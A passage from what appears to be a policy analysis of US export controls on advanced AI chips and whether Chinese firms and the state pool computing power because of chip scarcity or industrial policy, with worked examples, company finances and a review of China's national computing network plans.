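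A listing restricts what others may supply to a firm. It doesn't freeze the firm's assets or stop it from trading inside China, so a listed firm can still buy Huawei's chips and rent capacity from a Chinese data centre. The main exception is capacity on newly licensed H200s. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the Chinese importer must prevent listed firms from using those chips, even remotely. A listing therefore pushes a firm towards pools of Chinese-made chips or Nvidia chips that arrived before the controls.

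For years, a listed firm's subsidiaries could often avoid the restrictions if BIS hadn't named them too. BIS listed Inspur's parent group in March 2023, for example, but had to list several of its subsidiaries separately two years later. On 29 September 2025 BIS introduced the 50 percent affiliates rule, which automatically extends a listing to any company at least half owned by listed firms. After a trade truce between Trump and Xi, BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it. Whether the rule is back in force makes little difference for the most advanced chips, because sellers already need a licence to supply any company with a Chinese parent. The rule would matter more for ordinary components, and for H200 sales to a listed firm's unlisted subsidiaries.

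### Renting abroad

For most of this period, Chinese firms could rent advanced chips that they weren't allowed to buy. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its rules didn't cover providing computing power over the internet, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider wasn't sending the customer any goods, software or technology. So while chip exports to China fell, exports to countries with data centres that could serve China rose. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review (2026).

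In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. For the next eighteen months, little stopped large rentals of computing power, though BIS warned data centres that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of military use.

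On 19 November 2026, BIS restricted rented computing power through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the remote access rule. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. If a data centre takes on such customers after it receives the chips, the centre's owner or operator needs the licence.

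The threshold of 12,000,000 is equivalent to just under 758 H100s, which count for 15,832 each. National Law Review puts the equivalent at 334 B200s or 223 B300s. This is small compared with frontier training. The 100,000 chips that Tencent reportedly planned to lease from Oracle would have been about 130 times the threshold, even if they had been H100s. But 758 chips are still useful, so the rule mainly restricts the largest projects. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, released in December 2024. With 758 H800s working equally efficiently, the run would have taken about five months instead of two.

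The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad notes in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that the rule's text doesn't settle whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. Suppose twenty Chinese start-ups each rent 50 H100s in the same data centre. If the count is per customer, each is far below the threshold of 758. If it covers all of them together, the total is 1,000 and the data centre needs a licence, even though no single start-up could train a large model there. The second reading would also discourage data centres from taking many small Chinese customers.

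The rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites that work as a single pool over physical or digital connections, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several of them. The rule also applies when a non-Chinese customer uses a data centre to train models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

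Suppliers have to ask data centres who their customers are and who owns those customers. If a data centre can't or won't say, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. This could make some data centres turn away Chinese customers they could legally serve.

The rule has two notable gaps. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) describes these systems as non-generative, and the exemption requires a report to BIS. The exemption may still help a company's AI research indirectly, because running video recommendations on rented chips abroad can free its chips at home for training. National Law Review also reads the rule as not covering data centres inside the US, because the chips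 there haven't been exported.

BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that they will be diverted to China. The requirement applies no matter how little computing power a data centre provides to Chinese customers. Companies with headquarters in the US don't need these licences, but their suppliers must report the shipments every month.

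Data centres that already provided Chinese companies with more computing power than the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. AnJie Broad puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and stresses that applying by then isn't enough. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule could end most large rentals or leave many in place.

Lawyers also disagree about when the restriction began. BIS claims its 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company would remotely use more than half of a data centre's computing power, because the exporter was supplying the chips "for" that company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had backed a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently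 because it believed it needed one.

Firms behaved as though large rentals were legal, whether or not a court would have agreed. Any effect of this restriction on their behaviour should therefore appear from November 2026, or from the weeks before, when officials were already pressing companies such as Oracle. If firms can't renew foreign leases, the obvious replacement is capacity in Chinese data centres.

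### Rules for all firms and rules for named firms

The controls on chips, equipment and foreign rentals apply to Chinese firms in general, so Alibaba and a ten-person start-up face the same ban on buying B200s. A listing applies only to the named organisation and, when the affiliates rule is in force, to companies it mostly owns. Country-wide controls can therefore explain why Chinese firms might pool more after 2022, while listings can explain why Zhipu might pool more than an unlisted competitor such as Moonshot AI.

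The extra burden of a listing has changed over time. From 2019 to late 2022, SenseTime generally couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips, while its unlisted rivals legally could. The country-wide controls then closed much of that gap by keeping the best chips from everyone, although unlisted firms could still buy the weaker versions that Nvidia made for China. Since January 2026 the gap has widened again on paper, because unlisted firms can qualify for H200s and listed firms can't. Beijing's import limits make the practical difference smaller.

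BIS listed Sugon and Inspur partly because of their military connections, and firms with such connections may share computing power with state bodies for reasons unrelated to a chip shortage.

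## The case that pooling is a way to survive chip scarcity

US rules often leave a Chinese firm with fewer chips than it needs to train a large model. The firm can wait, train a smaller model, or use someone else's chips. If pooling is a way to survive this shortage, most of it would happen even without an order from Beijing or a belief that AGI is close.

This explanation holds only if chips are scarce mainly because of US restrictions, and if firms respond by sharing chips rather than hoarding them, serving fewer customers or giving up. There is plenty of evidence of a shortage. The evidence that firms share chips because of it is patchier, and is much stronger for renting than for mergers.

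### Three labs with 15,000 chips

Suppose three labs, A, B and C, own 5,000 chips each. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed, which allows for idle time. Each lab wants to train one model that takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

A lab working alone performs 5,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, 3 × 10²⁵ operations take 15 million seconds, or about 174 days, and all three labs finish at the same time.

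If the labs instead take turns on all 15,000 chips, each run takes a third as long, so Lab A finishes after about 58 days, Lab B after 116 and Lab C after 174. Lab A gets its model almost four months earlier than it would have alone, and no lab finishes later. That is a big gain when the American lead is about six and a half months.

This assumes that the chips lose no efficiency when the labs combine them. The table shows how many days each lab waits for its model if the chips do lose efficiency.

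| Lab | Alone | Sharing, no loss | Sharing, 10% loss | Sharing, one-third loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 174 | 58 | 64 | 87 |
| B | 174 | 116 | 129 | 174 |
| C | 174 | 174 | 193 | 260 |
| Average | 174 | 116 | 129 | 174 |

If sharing causes any loss, Lab C does worse by taking part, so the others would have to pay it or let it go first next time. If the loss reaches a third, the average gain also disappears.

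Labs that could buy chips freely wouldn't need to pool them. Each could buy another 10,000 chips, finish in 58 days and keep its plans private. The chips would cost each lab about $440 million at the H100's original price. If labs are willing to share, something is probably stopping them from buying, whether US rules or a lack of money.

The example also depends on the labs being the same size. Suppose Lab A has 13,000 of the chips and the other two have 1,000 each. Lab A would finish in 67 days on its own. Sharing would let it finish only nine days sooner, and its chips would then spend almost four months training its competitors' models. Labs B and C would be eager to share, since each would need well over two years alone, but Lab A would have no reason to agree unless they paid it.

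Scarcity therefore gives small firms a strong reason to seek other people's chips, but large firms little reason to share theirs for free. If scarcity drives pooling, most pooling should be rental, where the owner gets paid and the customer can leave.

### Renting in South-East Asia

Chinese firms rented a lot of computing power abroad before the remote access rule. Alibaba and ByteDance were increasingly training their most advanced models in South-East Asia, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*. The data centres, in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, belonged to non-Chinese operators. The leases were legal at the time, but the US House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would let BIS regulate remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access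 Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

The timing suggests that US policy was an important cause. Singapore operators told the Financial Times that demand from Chinese firms had grown since April 2025, when Washington tightened controls on the H20 and similar chips. Soon afterwards, the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which had threatened these leases. Within weeks, Chinese firms had lost a source of chips at home and gained a safer one abroad. Both changes resulted from US policy, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

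Renting abroad is also inconvenient, so a firm with enough good chips at home would probably avoid it. Private data can't leave China, so a company that trains a model in Malaysia has to bring the model back to China for any further training on Chinese users' data. Many companies then run their finished models on chips from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers.

DeepSeek is an exception that fits the survival explanation. It stockpiled Nvidia chips before the US ban and continued to train inside China, so it had less need to rent. But DeepSeek is only one firm, and Tom's Hardware reports that observers suspect it of using shell companies to get around the restrictions.

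China's own rules may also have led some firms to use data centres in Malaysia. Beijing has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, so a developer that wants Nvidia hardware can't expect to find new supplies there.

Alibaba and ByteDance also remained competitors, each renting chips separately to train its own model rather than pooling them. Renting abroad is good evidence that firms wanted more chips than they could get at home, but it isn't evidence that scarcity makes rivals cooperate.

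### iFlytek and Zhipu

iFlytek is the obvious example of a firm that an Entity List designation may have pushed towards Chinese partners. BIS listed it in October 2019, and in October 2023 iFlytek and Huawei announced a large cluster of Chinese-made chips for training iFlytek's models.

A firm cut off from Nvidia would plausibly do this, but the listing can't be the whole explanation, because the announcement came four years later. By then, ChatGPT had made large models a priority for the whole industry, and the US had extended its chip controls to all of China. The listing may explain why iFlytek chose Huawei as its partner, but not why it wanted a big cluster in 2023. In addition, a cluster that a supplier builds with one customer counts as pooling only if other organisations use it.

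Zhipu is a better test because its published finances cover the years before BIS added it to the Entity List in January 2025 and the first months after. Zhipu released them when it prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong. The table shows what it paid outside suppliers for computing services used in research and development (R&D).

| Period | Computing fees, million yuan | Share of R&D spending |
|---|---|---|
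| 2022 | 14.6 | 17% |
| 2023 | 311.7 | 59% |
| 2024 | 1,552.8 | 71% |
| First half of 2025 | 1,145.1 | 72% |

Zhipu was already spending most of its research budget on other companies' computing power more than a year before BIS listed it. Its computing fees in the first half of 2025 were 90% higher than a year earlier but took up almost the same share of R&D spending. Zhipu also didn't come to depend on one provider. Its largest supplier of any kind accounted for 33% of its purchases in 2022 and only 13% in the first half of 2025. If the listing changed how Zhipu obtained computing power, the change doesn't show up in these figures.

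Zhipu told investors that the listing had done it no material harm, because it hadn't relied on any item covered by US export rules. eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO* reports instead that the listing limited Zhipu's access to some US technology and suppliers.

Both accounts could be true. Under BIS's old advice on rented computing power, Zhipu could have trained on a supplier's Nvidia chips and still said truthfully that it hadn't relied on controlled items. Zhipu also warned investors that US limits on cloud computing could hurt its business. A company that used only Chinese chips in Chinese data centres would have little reason to worry about those limits, although companies selling shares tend to list even unlikely risks.

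Lack of money is a simpler explanation for why Zhipu rents computing power. It lost $329 million on revenue of $27.3 million in the first half of 2025, largely because of development costs such as computing power, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to 640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). A company in that position would probably rent most of its chips even if Nvidia were free to sell it any chip, though the restrictions may have raised the price Zhipu paid or left it with worse chips.

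### Rationing customers

By 2026 the shortage was affecting ordinary users. In April, Caixin Global's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported that developers and cloud companies were limiting access and raising prices because demand had outgrown chip supply.

The details for each firm come from an AI-generated summary that accompanies the article, so they deserve some caution. Zhipu cut sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their previous level in January and gave some subscribers refunds in April. Moonshot AI and ByteDance repeatedly restricted access to their models. Tencent and Baidu imposed quotas on cloud customers, and Alibaba's cloud business stopped selling its basic coding package.

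US restrictions were only part of the cause of the chip scarcity. Demand also rose as users took up AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, which can need tens or hundreds of times as much computing power per task. Chip supply was also tight worldwide. Nvidia, AMD and Google all depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, whose next factories for advanced 3-nanometre chips won't start production until 2027 or 2028.

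Anthropic, an American company that can buy any chip on the market, was also limiting use. In April it stopped supporting some third-party agent tools under its subscriptions. Chinese firms would probably have been short of computing power that spring even without export controls, though not as badly.

Their response fits poorly with the survival explanation. They raised prices, set quotas and turned customers away, none of which involves sharing chips. One reason may be that most of this demand was for inference. The three labs in the example can take turns because a training run can wait 58 days, but people using a chatbot expect an answer right away. When every company's users arrive at once, no company has idle chips to lend.

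Alibaba pooled chips internally. During the Spring Festival holiday in February, its Qwen unit suspended non-essential work across departments to free computing power for AI models. This is a clear case of a chip shortage leading a company to concentrate its computing power without state involvement. But Alibaba already owned all the chips and could tell its departments what to do, and getting two companies to agree is much harder.

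### Rationing factory output

The Chinese government has also done some rationing. In *America's semiconductor restrictions are biting in China*, a Wall Street Journal report from November 2025, Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan (2025) write that officials intervened in how SMIC distributes its output. The officials were trying to put Huawei first because it relies on SMIC's technology to make AI chips. The reporters cite unnamed people familiar with the matter.

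TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch*, which summarises the same report, cites Saif Khan, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, on the size of the shortage. Khan said China would still fall short of its own demand even if it made five times as many chips as it was thought to be making.

A chip shortage explains why somebody had to decide who got SMIC's capacity, but not why government officials made that decision, when SMIC could have sold to the highest bidder, or why they favoured Huawei. Other Chinese companies were competing for the same capacity and hadn't agreed to give it up.

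Even so, this doesn't much resemble a programme to build AGI, because officials were directing manufacturing capacity to a company that sells chips to many developers rather than giving finished chips to one lab. It could be a sensible first step towards such a programme, since more Huawei chips would help any later effort, but a government that only wanted a strong domestic chip industry would do the same.

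Beijing may also have made the shortage worse. TrendForce notes that the authorities had reportedly ordered state-backed data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, which pushed more buyers towards the few that China could make. A firm that couldn't get Huawei chips in late 2025 was therefore affected by Chinese policy as well as American restrictions.

Wei and colleagues also report, again from unnamed sources, that DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 because it didn't have enough chips. If that's right, one of China's best-known labs accepted a delay, and any help it got from others wasn't enough to prevent it. This is a problem for both main explanations. Scarcity evidently doesn't always lead firms to pool enough chips to stay on schedule, and a leadership racing to AGI would presumably have found some chips for DeepSeek, unless it favored another lab.

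### The failed merger of Sugon and Hygon

Firms give up more in a merger than in other forms of pooling, so merging to get chips would be a sign of desperation. The plan to combine Sugon and Hygon at first looks like an example. Both companies had been on the US Entity List since June 2019. In May 2025 Hygon, a processor designer, announced it would acquire Sugon, a server maker. It offered 0.5525 of its shares for each Sugon share, valuing Sugon at about 116 billion yuan ($16 billion), according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Chip Heavyweight Abandons Acquisition of Server Firm* (2025).

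Sugon had set up Hygon as a start-up and still owned 27.96% of it, according to Shine's *Hygon to acquire Sugon in US$16.2b share swap*. Sugon was also Hygon's largest customer.

Hygon and Sugon didn't describe their merger as a response to a shortage of training chips. TMTPost's *China's Chip Industry Gets Its Defining Deal* reports that Hygon's chief executive wanted to build a company covering chips, complete systems and software. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Hygon to Merge With Top Shareholder Dawning Amid China’s M&A Push* gives a similar aim (Dawning is another name for Sugon) and adds that new regulations encouraging mergers stood to help the deal. Li's *Hygon–Sugon merger retools China's AI backbone with full-stack compute integration* notes that many people saw the merger as fitting Beijing's plans to consolidate computing infrastructure and become more self-reliant.

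US restrictions may still have influenced the deal indirectly, since a listed company has more reason than most to want a complete Chinese supply chain within one company. But the deal would have joined a chip designer to a company that puts its chips into servers, as if Lab A had merged with the firm that builds its machines. That might have led to better or cheaper servers, but the three labs would still have had only 15,000 chips between them.

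On 10 December 2025 Hygon abandoned the plan, citing changes in market conditions and the complexity of the merger. Caixin Global's *China's Semiconductor M&A Spree Hits Snag on Valuation Clashes* (2025) attributes the decision to large swings in both companies' share prices. Hygon was to pay in shares at a fixed ratio, so if its share price had doubled while Sugon's stayed the same, it would have paid twice as much as it intended.

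Other deals in the sector were also failing at the time. TrendForce reports that companies most often blamed a failure to agree on the main terms, and that market swings could leave an agreed price favouring only one side.

Hygon said that cancelling the merger wouldn't seriously affect its business or its cooperation with Sugon. This is believable, even though companies usually say something similar when a deal collapses, because the two firms had worked together for years and survived six years on the Entity List without merging.

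The case gives little support to the AGI explanation either. Beijing was encouraging mergers, and an investment arm of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute owned part of Sugon, but share prices still stopped the deal. Leaders who urgently wanted the two companies combined could presumably have found a way around that.

### Whether AI labs have merged to get chips

There is even less evidence that a shortage of chips has driven leading AI labs to merge. Caixin Global named four start-ups in its April 2026 account of the shortage: Zhipu, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax. In October all four were still separate companies. Zhipu and MiniMax had gone public, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI might do the same, according to Mint.

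People in the industry expect mergers eventually. Zhipu told investors that rising costs would rapidly concentrate model development in a small group of leading companies. Alex Liu, a Bank of America analyst quoted in Mint, counted more than ten AI labs in China in October 2026. He expected the number to fall but thought it hard to say which labs would survive.

If chip scarcity were already forcing the leading developers to combine, the result would be hard to hide, because well-known models would disappear or change owners. Smaller deals would be easy to miss, so a small lab may have quietly sold itself, or a large company may have hired away a whole team and taken over its chips.

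Investors are instead giving labs the money to stay independent. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with backing from Tencent, and possibly as much as $15 billion. The round hadn't closed. Zhipu planned to raise up to 15 billion yuan (about $2 billion) in Shanghai only five months after its Hong Kong share sale, according to Lee, in *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return*. (Knowledge Atlas is Zhipu's English corporate name.)

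New developers are also joining the competition. In *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, Osawa describes three big companies from other parts of the tech industry that are starting to build large models, and compares them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. The phone maker Xiaomi already has models that rank slightly above those of Zhipu and MiniMax. Peng adds that a former core engineer on Tencent's main AI models was raising money for his own start-up.

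DeepSeek can't legally buy a B200 in China however much it raises, so a supporter of the survival explanation could reply that funding doesn't solve its chip shortage. But DeepSeek could use the money to buy Huawei's chips or rent chips from other companies, and investors would be unlikely to offer $12 billion to a company they thought couldn't get enough of either. Tencent also runs a large cloud business, so its investment could in principle bring DeepSeek more computing power without DeepSeek giving up its independence.

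The new entrants are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Each one needs chips that an existing lab could have used, so a scarce supply has to be split among more firms. If the shortage were severe enough to force competitors to combine, the number of developers would probably be falling already.

The number of independent Chinese AI developers may soon fall for reasons other than chip scarcity. By October 2026, Zhipu and MiniMax had together lost about $150 billion in market value from their peaks. Both were still losing money in a price war, and MiniMax's shares had dropped below their initial offering price. If either company agrees to a takeover next year, lack of money will be at least as likely a cause as lack of chips. Blaming US restrictions would require showing that the seller could have carried on if it had been allowed to buy the chips it wanted.

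### Where the survival explanation works

The survival explanation best fits renting, especially abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance had a clear need, paid for what they used and kept control of their own models. Demand also rose when the US cut off one of their supplies at home. The explanation is weaker for Zhipu, because the company was also short of money and already rented most of its computing power before BIS listed it.

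The argument also makes sense of partnerships between developers and Chinese chipmakers, such as iFlytek's with Huawei. These companies aren't direct rivals as two labs are, and each gets something it lacks. But none of the cases here involves competing labs taking turns on the same cluster, which is the arrangement the three-lab example shows to be rational. That may be because labs distrust each other or find it easier to rent.

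Scarcity only partly explains government allocation. The shortage gave officials a reason to ration SMIC's output, but it didn't require them to choose Huawei. Scarcity is weakest as an explanation for mergers. The one large deal between listed firms wouldn't have given any lab more chips, and it fell through while chips were scarce. If leading labs do start to combine, scarcity shouldn't be assumed to be the cause, because they have already come through at least a year of severe shortages without combining.

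## The case that pooling is industrial policy

China's government plans shared computing much as it plans railways and power grids. Officials choose the locations, state companies do much of the building, and users of every kind pay for what they need. According to the industrial-policy explanation, most pooling is a result of this planning and would continue even if Nvidia could sell China any chip and no leader had ever considered AGI.

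Considerable evidence supports the view that pooling is industrial policy. State plans for shared computing predate the AI chip controls and mostly serve ordinary customers, and Beijing has turned down American chips it could have had. But US restrictions have since given officials another reason to carry out the same plans, and the two reasons are hard to separate.

### Plans older than the chip controls

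| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Guangdong and Shenzhen found Peng Cheng Laboratory |
| December 2020 | National agencies issue guidance on linking big-data centres into one system |
| 2021 | The state planning agency launches the national computing network |
| February 2022 | The East Data, West Computing project begins |
| **October 2022** | **The US restricts AI chip sales to all of China** |
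| October 2023 | Beijing issues an action plan for computing infrastructure |
| March 2026 | The 15th Five-Year Plan includes the network |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg reports a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan |
| September 2026 | The industry ministry sets a computing target for 2030 |
| October 2026 | The party's Central Committee and the State Council endorse the network again |
| November 2026 | Three agencies issue a roadmap for communications and computing |

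Peng Cheng Laboratory, in Shenzhen, is the earliest of these. The two governments founded it to bring together talent, money and machines for advanced research, according to *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a paper from MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China. Huawei used the laboratory's machines to develop PanGu, an early family of large models that ran on Huawei's own Ascend 910 chips. The laboratory and Huawei also lead C2NET, a project that links AI centres, data centres and supercomputers and shares out their capacity. Gao Wen, who runs the laboratory, compares this to electricity, which people buy without caring where the power station is.

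East Data, West Computing applied the same idea to the whole country. China's western provinces have cheap land and electricity, while most of the demand for computing comes from the crowded east, so the government decided to process more eastern data in the west. It has since set up eight national hubs and ten clusters of data centres across fourteen provinces and regions. The project began before Washington announced its ban on chips and nine months before ChatGPT came out, so its planners can't have designed it around the ban or the rush to build large chatbots.

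However, the US was putting pressure on Chinese technology firms well before October 2022. BIS added Huawei to its Entity List in May 2019, and everything in the table except the founding of Peng Cheng Laboratory came after that. Beijing had just seen its biggest technology company lose its suppliers, so it had good reason to want computing centres full of Chinese chips. The dates therefore show that Beijing didn't need the AI chip controls to start pooling, but earlier US pressure may still have played a part.

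### Aims in the official texts

The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) includes the national computing network in its infrastructure chapter, alongside railways, power lines and reservoirs. It calls for building infrastructure somewhat ahead of demand, but not too far ahead. A later section on computing covers national hubs, renewable electricity, Chinese hardware and software, government rental of capacity, and lower prices for small businesses. That section doesn't mention US restrictions, although elsewhere the plan criticizes growing protectionism and calls for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips.

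In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. AGI appears in one phrase, where the planners encourage exploring ways to develop 通用人工智能, the ambiguous Chinese term for general AI. Another contributor, Johanna Costigan, thinks officials see AGI as a worthwhile long-term research subject. She points out that they left it out of the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year.

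The item that best fits an AGI programme concerns "ultra-large" AI clusters, since helping small businesses doesn't require clusters that large. But the planners ask only for a study of whether to build them.

In September, the industry ministry (MIIT) set a target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing by 2030, according to City News Service's *China's Telecom Blueprint Pairs 6G Ambitions With AI Infrastructure Push*. (An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second.) The ministry also wants more use of Chinese chips, a better match between supply and demand, and inference capacity close to the applications that need it. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) puts capacity at 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177% in a year. Reaching 9,800 by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 40% a year, so the target allows for a sharp slowdown, which is odd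 for a government that thinks it must move fast. Chinese officials may have chosen a number they were sure to beat, or one they thought their chip factories could support.

The most authoritative text is *Opinions on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026), which the Central Committee and the State Council issued on 9 October. "New quality productive forces" is the party's phrase for growth driven by new technology. The network appears next to a national blockchain network, under a heading on combining the digital economy with industries such as manufacturing. Neither AGI nor chip restrictions appear in the text. The passage on AI is about older industries, as well as cars, phones and humanoid robots. The two bodies also threaten to punish officials who cause heavy losses through blind investment.

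A week later Xi visited a computing hub at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. He called the network an important decision by the party's central leadership and urged officials to ensure that finished projects ran efficiently, according to *習近平考察內蒙 拓展算力優勢* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026). On the same day, at a meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang, the cabinet called AI a key variable for future development and said practical applications should lead innovation. The government's main numerical goals for AI are also about use. The State Council's 2025 "AI+" opinions call for smart devices, AI agents and similar products to reach a 70% adoption rate by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

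*China’s 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026) reports that the November roadmap includes clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. Clusters of that size are small for frontier training. Most of the roadmap concerns communications. Global Times' *China's 2030 roadmap targets 6G, computing networks* reports that MIIT describes the new communications network as a nervous system for the economy.

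These texts are fairly good evidence about the network, but much weaker evidence about anything Beijing may be doing outside it. Provincial governments, banks and state companies use them to decide what to build, and officials can't easily gather the country's chips for one project while telling thousands of subordinates to spread computing across factories and small firms. What the texts leave out is less informative, because leaders who had secretly decided to build AGI wouldn't announce it in a policy document, and they might not want to advertise a shortage of chips either.

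### The 2 trillion yuan plan

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China's government was drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion (about 2 trillion yuan, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa) on data centres over five years. *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* relies on unnamed people familiar with the discussions. Under the plan, state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres and connect them, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. Most of the money would come from government debt and state investment funds. The plan was at an early stage and could change.

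Bloomberg describes the 2 trillion yuan plan as Beijing's most aggressive attempt yet to lay the foundations for Chinese AI, and as part of an ambition to surpass the US. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that Chinese companies will invest 932 billion yuan in AI infrastructure in 2026 and over 1.2 trillion in 2027. Spread over five years, the plan comes to 400 billion yuan a year, less than half the forecast for 2026.

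Adding the state plan to Rhodium's figure may count some spending twice, because Rhodium's forecast includes China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, and the first two are among the companies that would carry out the plan. The plan makes up 30% of a total of 1,332 billion yuan a year if none of the spending overlaps, and 43% of 932 billion if all of it does. In either case, more than half of the money lies outside the plan, though these shares are rough because they compare a five-year average with a single year.

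Bloomberg's sources also said the $295 billion excluded spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, and it was unclear how the network would work with their data centres. If China's leaders were gathering chips for AGI, they would need to work that out, since those firms run some of the country's best AI teams. Rhodium expects state investment to keep going mainly into chips rather than the labs that build the most advanced models.

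State money could become more important if the companies run out of their own. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025, but negative 16 billion in the first half of 2026. At a press conference in June, a spokeswoman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, said that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network (Science and Technology Daily, *全国一体化算力网加快建设*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with a network funded mostly by government bonds, unless she meant that customers would decide how to use it.

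### Cheap electricity and idle machines

The network's geography clearly reflects regional development. Computing centres in Inner Mongolia pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour for electricity, less than half the price around Beijing or Shanghai, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. By May 2026 the region had about a seventh of China's AI computing power. China Daily reports that 20 of the country's 30 leading private computing companies had set up there. Regardless of US policy, poor regions with plenty of wind and sun gain an industry, and the power grid gains customers for electricity that might otherwise go to waste.

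The machines had often stood idle. Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the research firm Trivium China and another DigiChina contributor, writes that local governments raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them. *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, calls the result "computing islands" because each region built its own facilities to its own standards. At a centre in Zhengzhou that holds tens of thousands of Chinese AI chips, an executive told Xinhua that central scheduling had raised use across its network from under 50% to full capacity. The executive works for a subsidiary of Sugon, the listed server maker, and the full-capacity figure may be exaggerated. Even so, fully using machines that stand idle half the time would double the computing they do, the same gain as buying a second set and using it half the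 time.

Many machines were idle while Chinese AI firms were turning customers away for lack of chips, because a firm that needs 10,000 fast, well-connected chips can't do much with a few hundred slow ones in each of thirty cities. The network is therefore meant partly to fix waste from earlier industrial policy, and China would have that waste under any American export rules.

So far, the network gives officials limited control over the country's chips. At the end of 2025, a national trial platform could assign work to 110,000 petaflops (110 exaflops) of computing power, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That was about 7% of China's AI computing at the time, and roughly what 110,000 H100s can do if both figures use the same number format. The platform served the general economy, scientific research and government. By July 2026,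 Xinhua reports, a national monitoring and scheduling platform had connected about 70% of the country's AI computing. Officials may be able to monitor far more of it than they can assign. The share they can assign is worth watching because a working national scheduler could one day gather chips for a single project as well as spread them among many.

The network's online marketplace has over 10,000 business customers and more than 200 suppliers, so the network looks much more like a utility than a secret project.

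### The argument that US controls shaped the plans

MERICS and Schaefer both think US export controls are an important reason for these policies. If they are right, scarcity affects the state as well as firms, and the network isn't evidence for the industrial-policy explanation alone.

MERICS argues that China began organising its scarce computing power more efficiently "partly in response" to the controls. Its best evidence is that C2NET can combine different kinds of chips, which helps a country that has to make do with Huawei chips and whatever Nvidia chips it stockpiled. MERICS also expects better infrastructure to reduce the cost of using weaker hardware. But MERICS dates the national network to 2021, before the AI chip controls, so the controls can't explain why the project started, though they could explain why it grew and why its engineers now worry about mixing chips.

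Schaefer makes a similar argument about the Five-Year Plan. She thinks the controls are pushing Beijing towards policies that get more out of existing hardware: the national network, tighter limits on local data-centre projects, and encouragement for organisations to move to large public clouds. China's cloud utilisation rate is about 28%, against roughly 60% in the US. She argues that the government would concentrate on efficiency because officials can tell provinces where to build and whom to connect, while more state effort can't do much to speed up the engineering of better chips.

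The planners don't give export controls as their reason in the computing section, so Schaefer is inferring it from the policies, which is sensible. Suppose a city has 1,000 chips that are busy half the time. Keeping them busy three-quarters of the time would get as much extra work done as adding 500 chips at the current rate of use. In an open market, the city could buy those 500 chips for about $22 million at the H100's original price and leave its rate of use unchanged. If it can't buy them, better scheduling is the only way to get the same work done.

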